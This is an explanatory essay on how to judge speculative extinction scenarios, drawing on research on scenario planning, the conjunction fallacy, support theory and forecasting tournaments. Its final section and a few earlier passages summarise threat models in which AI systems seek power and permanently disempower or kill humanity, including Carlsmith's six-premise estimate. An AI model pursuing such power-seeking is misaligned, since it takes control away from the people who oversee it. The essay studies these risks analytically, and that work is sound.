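# Speculative scenarios about human extinction and survival: what they can and cannot show

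## What a scenario is and what it is asked to prove

A scenario is a described sequence of future events leading to an outcome. Military planners, oil companies and climate scientists write scenarios, as do people who want to know whether humanity will survive. The word comes from the theatre by way of Hollywood. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, adopted it for his hypothetical stories, reportedly because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found a similar emphasis in 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning. "Possible" occurs 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, while "probable" is not among the 26 most common terms. Most of the definitions come from one school of planning, whose members value plausibility, so the count doesn't show how everyone uses the word. People who write extinction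 scenarios, in particular, often want to establish more than plausibility.

### One story, three uses

An invented scenario about the collapse of civilisation might consist of four events: the blight, the ban, the war and the failed recovery. A new fungus destroys most of the world's wheat and rice. The large grain exporters respond by banning exports. Two nuclear-armed states that depend on imported grain go to war over what remains, and the war spreads until it has wrecked power grids, ports and fertiliser plants on every continent. The survivors never rebuild an industrial society.

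Someone might tell this story to show that civilisation could collapse permanently. One story is enough to show this if each event could follow from the ones before it, given what people know about fungi, trade and war. To refute the story, a critic has to show that one of the events could not follow. For instance, a plant pathologist might show that no single fungus could spread through both crops so fast. That would rule out this story, but not other ways civilisation could collapse.

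To show that collapse is probable, the writer also needs evidence of how often such blights occur, how exporters behave in a shortage, and how often food crises end in war, as well as an account of other ways collapse could happen. Adding detail to the story does not help show this, although it tends to make the story feel more likely.

The story can also help a government prepare. A government might rehearse it and find that its grain reserve would last six weeks. It can act on that finding without believing that the blight is coming or that this story is more likely than a dozen others. But it needs reason to think that a larger reserve would help enough to justify the cost, preferably in other emergencies too, such as a drought or a blocked shipping lane.

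Researchers who study the future make similar distinctions. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The last covers only part of preparation, because it begins from a desired end. They note that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call a prediction a scenario, but that many practitioners now do. According to Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, people who write scenarios often shun forecasts of probable futures, and people who study probable and possible futures are often at odds with those who study desirable ones.

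Much of the dispute about extinction comes from switching between these uses. A speaker presents the blight story as a likely future, is told that the war is improbable, and replies that nobody can rule it out, which defends only the claim that the story is possible. A critic shows that the story is far-fetched and concludes that civilisation is safe, although the criticism applies to only one route to disaster.

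*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents stories in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. In one, farmland comes to earn more under solar panels for machines than under crops, and people who have lost their economic and political power starve. Critch and Tsimerman explicitly offer the stories as answers to the question "But how?" and say that none of these futures is inevitable. This is a claim about what is possible. They also hope the stories will help build support for preventive measures, but the case for such measures needs further premises about how large the danger is or how much good the measures would do.

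Readers may treat a scenario as a prediction even when its stated purpose is different. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a memo written as if from June 2028, in which AI agents replace white-collar workers, consumer spending shrinks, borrowers with good credit default on their mortgages, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and American shares lose 38 per cent of their value. The preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", written in the hope of leaving readers better prepared. The next day Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called it a thought exercise but also used the words "forecasts" and "predicted" to describe what Citrini had written. That same day the Dow Jones index of American shares fell more than 800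 points, or 1.66 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction may have been partly responsible, though an economist at Bank of America also pointed to crowded positions in the market.

Those who replied to the memo also treated it as a forecast. The trading firm Citadel Securities objected that demand for software engineers was up 11 per cent on the year before (Lichtenberg, *The week the AI scare turned real*, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to a prediction of mass layoffs but a much weaker one to a rehearsal, since people rehearse for emergencies that have not begun.

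### The terms of the argument

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it similarly and lists a collapse without recovery among the ways it could happen. The entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that a collapse must be both global and irreversible to count. The blight story therefore qualifies only because of its last event. If the survivors rebuilt in two centuries, the war would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

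The definition of existential catastrophe is open to dispute. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a notion of doom that includes futures in which people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices, and they note that doom is less likely under a stricter definition. Two people who agree about everything that will happen can therefore give different figures for "existential risk" because they define it differently.

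A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how often a kind of event occurs. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, explains the idea with car insurance. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city, for example, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. No rule determines which class is the right one. In the blight story, later events have smaller reference classes. There have been many crop diseases and many export bans, hardly any wars between nuclear-armed states, and no permanent collapse of a worldwide industrial civilisation.

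A subjective probability is a number expressing how strongly a person believes something, and people can state one even when no frequencies support it. Bostrom means something stricter, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such numbers as guesses when neither a reference class nor a theory supports them, and people have long disputed whether a figure for extinction means anything. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Two experts on the failed recovery might be in that position if they disagree about whether a society without easily mined coal can industrialise again and know of no case that would settle it.

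### Two rules of probability

Everyone who assigns probabilities to a scenario has to follow the same arithmetic. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely versions of the coming decades. The blight (A) strikes in 20 of them, and the exporters impose a ban (B) in 12 of those 20. In the other 80, they impose a ban in 8 for some other reason. A and B therefore each have a probability of 0.2.

The probability of B on the assumption that A has happened is a conditional probability, here 12 out of 20, or 0.6. The product rule uses it to find how often both events happen:

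P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The sum rule gives the probability that at least one of them happens:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.28

We subtract the 12 futures with both events because adding the two groups counts them twice. If two events can't both happen, there is nothing to subtract. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of a stranger in the next seat on a plane, in which the probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. The rule applies even though he is one particular man and not a repeated experiment.

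Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). The blight and the ban are not independent, since a blight makes a ban much more likely. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 and concluding that both happen in 4 out of 100 futures, when they happen in 12. It would also mean concluding that at least one happens in 36 futures, when the correct number is 28. When events tend to occur together, assuming independence underestimates the probability of both and overestimates the probability of at least one.

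A conjunction, the claim that several things all happen, is never more probable than any one of them, and a disjunction, the claim that at least one of them happens, is never less probable than any one of them. Both rules hold whether or not the events are independent. Tversky and Kahneman stress that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another, so two people can obey every rule and still disagree completely about how probable the blight is.

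Suppose also that a blight followed by a ban leads to the war one time in ten, and that recovery permanently fails after one such war in twenty. The probability of the whole story is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0006, or six in ten thousand. Permanent collapse could also happen in other ways, so if the invented numbers were right, they would give only a minimum for its total probability.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast by its outcome

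A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance on a hundred different days can count how many were wet, and adjust later forecasts if the number is far from seventy. A forecaster of extinction can never build up such a record, because if the event happens, nobody is left to check the forecast.

Anyone alive to check a forecast of extinction after its date has passed will find that extinction did not happen, so the lowest forecast will always score best. Take two people who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and at 20 per cent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is set at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In 2101 the first forecaster would score 0.0001, the second 0.04, and a forecaster who had said zero would get a perfect 0. The ranking would be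 the same even if the danger really had been 20 per cent and humanity had been lucky.

A permanent collapse would leave witnesses, but they could not observe that it was permanent. A historian writing three centuries after the war could describe the ruins but could not tell whether recovery had failed or was only slow.

With most dangers, people can also learn from failure by seeing the damage, limiting it and changing the rules to prevent a repeat. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from failure", and that people must therefore act against harms that are still hypothetical. He adds that others could exploit speculative talk of danger to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more sceptical of extinction forecasts, also accept that concrete evidence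 may arrive too late. But they point out that governments have to choose among dangers and do not worry much about an alien invasion. Proof of an invasion might also come too late, so that possibility alone cannot show which untested danger deserves attention.

### Stories of survival

The blight story can also be told with a good outcome. The fungus spreads, plant breeders release a resistant strain within eighteen months, the exporters keep to an agreement to go on trading, and the importing states share their reserves until the next good harvest. This version also depends on four untested future events all happening, so anyone who presents it as the probable course also needs to estimate how likely each event is given the earlier ones.

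Optimists about AI often argue that it is more likely to help humanity avoid destroying itself than to cause its destruction. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of linked claims, finds 20 optimistic chains on whether advanced AI will protect humanity or succeed it. Several begin with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and reach this conclusion. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, observes that debates about AI and extinction normally take humanity's continued survival for granted and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Readers used to that starting point may not notice how much the optimistic arguments assume.

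Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity would survive. They identify four main ways: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the goals of such systems keep them from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They suggest that these survival stories may turn out to be as speculative as stories of destruction. They treat the four ways as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough, and say that humanity's prospects depend on how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently. If, for illustration, each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent if the failures are independent, but 50 per cent if the layers only ever fail together, from a single cause such as a race between rival states.

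## Why detailed and imagined futures seem more likely than they are

Each event that a writer adds to a scenario can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. Yet people often rate the more detailed of two descriptions as more probable, an error that Tversky and Kahneman call the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85 per cent, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

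Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller", even though it is true of fewer women. When the researchers left out the sketch of her and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone recognized that she could not be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Similarly, adding an event to a story about the future can make the story seem more likely by explaining how the outcome comes about, even though the added event cannot make the whole story more probable.

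### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, also in 1983. Any future with both events in it is a future with the suspension in it. But the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.)

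Each forecaster saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups and no individual contradicted himself. Both groups thought a break in relations very unlikely, but the estimated probability was more than three times as high when the scenario included the invasion. A difference of that size matters when the outcome is bad enough.

Two other pairs of questions gave similar results. Students in Canada put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent. Other students put the chance of a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood at 3.1 per cent, even though the first event includes the second. The Istanbul forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect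 the gap was smaller here because anyone who thinks of a large fall in consumption already thinks of high prices.

Adding a cause therefore seems to make an event look more likely, especially when the cause is plausible but would not have occurred to the reader. The same happened when students read about Mr P., a meek importer under police investigation, and ranked several things that the police might conclude. When the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked the killing as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, the figure was 50 per cent. He could have killed for revenge or in self-defence, so the version with the motive covers fewer possibilities.

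The forecasters in Istanbul had to estimate the chance that an invasion would happen and lead to a suspension. Suppose an invasion has a 1 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 40 per cent chance of leading to a suspension. The chance of both is then 0.4 per cent. The 40 per cent is easier to think about because it depends only on how likely an invasion is to cause a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people make these errors because they start from this higher figure and do not lower it enough.

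Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge two facts together to be more likely than one of them alone because they misread the question. In a problem about a health survey, some students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Their estimates for the combination averaged 45 per cent. A separate group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their answers averaged 59 per cent. The first group's estimates were lower, so they had not just given the conditional probability. In another version of the problem, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the equivalent error when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. Each fact was as likely as before, but age no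 longer helped to explain the heart attack.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set bounds on a probability. But they warn that scenarios can be highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities. One reason is that people make conjunction errors. Another is that a story makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

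Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all ten work is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), so the plan has a 40 per cent chance of failing even though no single step is likely to fail. Success is easier to imagine because each step will probably work, while any particular mishap is improbable. The hopeful version of the blight story depends on a similar chain, in which breeders, exporters and importing states all do their part. A story of destruction can too, if everything has to go wrong in a particular order and the many small ways somebody might stop it make dull reading.

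### Errors or misread questions

Critics have argued that people in these experiments understood the questions differently from the psychologists who wrote them. Someone might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman propose distinguishing errors from misunderstandings by how people respond to an explanation. People who made an error will usually accept that their thinking was wrong and that they should have known better, while people who misread the question will say that they knew the answer all along.

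Their evidence from doctors fits the first description. They gave 103 internists case histories with lists of symptoms to rank by likelihood. In 91 per cent of direct comparisons, on average, the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood each symptom as one of possibly several, so the ranking can't be explained by their having taken a symptom listed alone to be the patient's only one. Another 24 doctors discussed their own answers as a group. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and did not defend their answers.

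The wording of the question still greatly affects how many people make this error. In the health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the error. Among students who also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, the share fell to 11 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that thinking of individual men helps people to see one group as part of another. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that asking questions in terms of frequencies can reduce, and even eliminate, many errors of judgment.

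Kahneman and Tversky later replied with a frequency version of the Linda problem. Most people obeyed the rule when they estimated the size of both groups of women, but the error returned when different people estimated each group. Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, objected to the phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" in the question. In ordinary English, "we invited friends and colleagues" means friends as well as colleagues, not only people who are both. In Hertwig's own experiment in Munich, one group of students estimated, on average, that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers. A second group, who saw the disputed phrase, averaged 337. A third group, asked about bank tellers "who are active in the feminist movement", averaged 125, so changing the phrase had removed the effect.

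*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports new experiments that the two sides designed together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig proposed the phrase "and are", which he thought would make it clear that each woman had to fit both parts of the description, and he expected the conjunction effect to vanish. Kahneman expected it to remain. In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many were high school teachers, an unrelated category. In the second they saw no other category, and in the third they ranked and estimated five others.

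Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study online with 1,032 people and left out the unrelated categories. The average estimates for Linda were:

| Of 100 people like Linda, how many are ... | First experiment | Second | Third | 2021 replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
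| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, where "and are" produced no effect. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect. He also noted that adding five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimate for "and are" hardly changed. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask. Kahneman called the result of the second experiment a complete surprise. He suggested that people analyse a phrase more carefully when they see it alone, and that comparing it with other categories makes them more likely to judge by resemblance again.

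The replication is hard to reconcile with either view. With no other category to compare, "and are" should have removed the effect, but the estimate for the combined category was still about twice the estimate for bank tellers. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no difference between the two phrases, and so no support for the idea that "and" misled people. They also repeated a problem about James, a rebellious man from a family of artists, and found no effect. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

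So the error is real but depends on the story. Tversky and Kahneman say they built their problems to produce it, so a figure such as 85 per cent does not show how often people make it elsewhere. The experiments with separate groups are more relevant to scenarios, because someone who reads the blight story usually sees only that story and is not asked how likely a permanent collapse is from any cause. Frequencies help most when people judge the whole group and the part together. A reader can apply this by imagining a hundred versions of the coming decades, counting those that end in collapse, and then counting how many of those have a blight before the collapse.

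### Support theory and the effect of a list

A story adds detail by joining events together, but a writer can also add detail by listing the different ways one event could happen. If the list ends with "or in any other way", it does not change the event's probability, yet people's estimates still change. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that this happens because people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

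Each description has a degree of support, which stands for the strength of the evidence that the person can see for it. If H is the hypothesis under judgment and A is the alternative, the judged probability is H's share of the total support:

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give two reasons why it can increase support. A list can bring to mind possibilities that people would have neglected, and it can give more weight to those they had already considered. Adding up separate judgments of each item usually raises support further.

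Suppose a reader compares the hypothesis that civilisation collapses permanently this century with the hypothesis that it does not. The first has a support of 1 and the second a support of 9, in arbitrary units because only the ratio matters. The reader then judges the probability of collapse to be 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

If a reader's support is 1 for collapse and 9 for survival, the judged probability of collapse is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A writer then describes the collapse as following a crop blight, an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or anything else. If this list doubles the support for collapse, the judged probability rises to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18 per cent. A more hopeful writer instead lists the ways civilisation could survive: breeders save the harvest, rival states step back from war, the survivors of a war rebuild, or something else happens. For a reader who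 sees only this second list, if it doubles the support for survival, the judged probability of collapse falls to 1 / (1 + 18), or about 5 per cent. Neither list adds evidence about blights or wars, and a reader who sees both is back at 2 / (2 + 18), or 10 per cent.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged the same set of possibilities more likely when more of them were named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The others saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two further diagnoses. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together these covered the same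 possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. They gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

Here the longer list may well have improved the estimates by reminding doctors of appendicitis. Forgotten possibilities can't explain the result of a second experiment. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged how likely one of four prognoses was. On average they gave a 14 per cent chance that he would die in hospital, 26 per cent that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55 per cent that he would live between one and ten years, and 69 per cent that he would live longer than that. The four prognoses cover every possibility and can't overlap, so the estimates should total 100 per cent, but they total 164.

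Suppose four outcomes would each have a support of 3 if a person considered them by name. Someone judging one of them compares it with "anything else", and the other three, unnamed, have a combined support of perhaps 6 instead of 9. The formula then gives 3 / (3 + 6), or 33 per cent. If each outcome is judged separately in this way, the four judgments total 133 per cent.

Redelmeier and colleagues had one group of medical students estimate the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital and another estimate his chance of dying there. The answers were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99. If people simply overrated whatever a question mentioned, this total should also have been more than 100. The result agrees with support theory, in which the probabilities of two opposite outcomes always total 100 per cent. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and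 colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs totalled more than 100 per cent and others in which they totalled less. Support theory's formula therefore describes many judgments well, but not all.

More information can make people's probability judgments add up to even more than 100 per cent. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The total was further above 100 per cent when the text contained stronger evidence against every suspect. People who see a strong case against one suspect apparently think less carefully about the others. Similarly, somebody who reads persuasive books on pandemics, nuclear war and AI may give each catastrophe a high probability without comparing them.

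Unpacking can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache and told them that many diagnoses were possible. When the researchers named only sinusitis, 20 per cent of the students recommended a brain scan. When they also named four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did.

None of this shows which estimate is right. A general description can make estimates too low because people overlook real dangers, and a long list can make them too high. Someone who argues that many routes lead to catastrophe can also inflate the total by counting overlapping routes twice, even if readers judge each route accurately.

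### Tetlock's experts imagine the future of Canada

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a way to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that imagining many futures makes a client less attached to any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, which draws on forecasts he collected from political and economic experts over almost twenty years. He called some of the experts hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and others foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast more accurately. One would expect them to benefit most from an exercise in open-mindedness, or at least not to be harmed by it.

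*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100 per cent. They then gave probabilities for a branching set of more specific futures, with different election and referendum results, with and without an economic downturn, and with more or less bitterness between the two sides. These added up to 158 per cent on average, and to 209 per cent among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory.

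According to the economics site Econlib, the exercise also led people to assign higher probabilities to events that did not happen, and it did the most harm to foxes who specialised in the subject. The site quotes Tetlock's explanation that as the stories become vivid it grows "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". A specialist can presumably supply more detail for each branch, and a fox is more willing to take a strange branch seriously. Hedgehogs were protected because they dismissed odd hypotheticals more readily.

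Dividing every number by 1.58 brings a total of 158 per cent back to 100, but it does not restore the original forecast. An expert might begin with an 80 per cent chance that Canada will hold together and a 20 per cent chance that it will break up. After the exercise, the branches in which it holds together add up to 98 per cent and those in which it breaks up add up to 60. Dividing by 1.58 gives 62 and 38 per cent. The chance of a break-up has nearly doubled, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Collins reports that something like this happened to the foxes. After they adjusted their numbers to total 100 per cent, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

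Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happened to Canada. The higher estimates for events that did not happen are weaker evidence, because Canada might have come close to breaking up, and two topics are too few for luck to even out. Tetlock's exercise also gives little support to the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that prolonged speculation makes people pessimistic. By Econlib's account, every outcome seemed more likely after the exercise, including those in which Canada survived.

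### A trial of scenario training

Scenarios did better in a much larger experiment. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Tetlock helped lead a team that used the tournament to test training methods. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italian prime minister before 2012, and could update their answers until each question closed.

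In the first year the team randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change, and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, the error Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to look for reference classes, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to guard against overconfidence and the neglect of base rates (how often such events happen in general).

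Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training (t = 3.25), and those with probability training were more accurate than those with scenario training (t = 2.23). A t statistic compares the gap between two groups with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. With about 530 people in each group, these values correspond to gaps of roughly 0.20 and 0.14 standard deviations. Both gaps are small, and the evidence for the second is weaker.

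The raw scores show where the gains came from. They are averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for all possible answers, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
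| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Scenario training helped nearly as much as probability training at the start, when forecasters knew least, but didn't help in the middle weeks. Among people who worked in teams, it improved the average score from 0.42 to 0.36 in the first week (lower is better), but in the final week those with scenario training scored slightly worse than those without it (0.24 against 0.22). Perhaps imagining alternatives helps people make a first estimate and is less useful once there is news to follow, though the trial was not designed to test that explanation.

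Scenario training did help when it included a warning about totals, but it is unclear whether the warning was the reason, because the course taught several things at once and no group took it without the warning. Tetlock's experts also had to put a number on every branch of a large tree, while the forecasters in the tournament usually answered questions with two possible outcomes, where a total of 158 per cent was unlikely. The forecasters also saw their scores, which gave them a reason to correct themselves. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues measured success on events that resolved after about three months on average, and forecasters of extinction cannot get feedback of that kind.

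Probability training helps forecasters by teaching them to look for a reference class. They ask how often governments fall in a given period before considering how a particular government might fall. That rate comes from outside the story, so it stays the same however vivid the story becomes. For permanent collapse, and for several of the later events in the blight story, the reference class is empty or nearly so. People therefore lack the most useful check where they depend most on imagination.

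### When a story feels plausible

A reader who finds a scenario convincing should distrust the feeling, since a well-chosen cause can produce it without making the outcome any more likely. But the experiments don't show how much to lower an estimate. One Istanbul group gave 0.14 per cent for a single event, and the other gave 0.47 per cent for that event together with an invasion of Poland. These numbers can't both be right, but the lower one may have been the mistake, if mentioning the invasion reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, describing the general tendency as overestimating events that fit a familiar pattern, underestimating those that do not, or both.

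It is also wrong to dismiss a scenario as a conjunction fallacy just because it is detailed. The fallacy is to rate the detailed story as more probable than its outcome alone. Someone who tells a detailed story and gives it a low probability has made no error. A prosecutor who adds a guessed motive to a murder charge makes the accusation less probable than the charge alone, but the guess may still be correct.

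Several of the experiments suggest ways to reduce the distortion. Readers can estimate the probability of the outcome before reading the story, then check that their estimate for the story is no higher. Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple method that removes the effect, but they advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail rather than weigh one specific diagnosis against an unspecified "anything else". For the blight, this would mean describing the futures in which the harvest recovers or the war stays limited in as much detail as the one in which everything fails. Requiring the probabilities to total 100 per cent catches the most obvious errors, though the foxes' experience shows that it does not correct a forecast that the exercise has already distorted.

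How implausible an event seems is no safer a guide to its likelihood. One question in the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which this had happened, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, whom the South Korean coast guard had caught fishing illegally, stabbed an officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that this surprised everyone, and that the trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A forecaster who had listed ways in which a confrontation might turn deadly would probably not have thought of broken glass, but the original 20 per cent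 estimate allowed for deaths from unforeseen causes.

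## Splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

A forecaster who distrusts a vivid story can split it into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The invented numbers in the blight story multiply to six in ten thousand. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) seriously estimated the risk of one kind of AI catastrophe this way, in which systems that people can no longer control permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith, then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such dangers, gave numbers because he thought they would make it easier for people to say where they disagreed with him than a phrase like "significant risk" would.

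### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and their plans take account of what they could gain from power over people. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

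| By 2070 ... | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| some APS systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
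| this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The numbers are below 100 per cent because things might go well in particular ways. The incentives might be weak because collections of specialised tools can do the same work. Developers might train most of the dangerous tendencies out of their systems, or find them in tests. Carlsmith also thought that a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, might frighten governments into acting in time.

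The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to every estimate, with the last capped at 100 per cent, raises the product to 12.7 per cent. Subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.6 per cent. So a reader who differs modestly from Carlsmith on every premise, always in the same direction, can reach a probability more than twice his or less than a third of it. Changes to the lower estimates matter most, because going from 40 to 50 per cent multiplies the result by 1.25, while going from 95 to 100 multiplies it by only 1.05. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the answer ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

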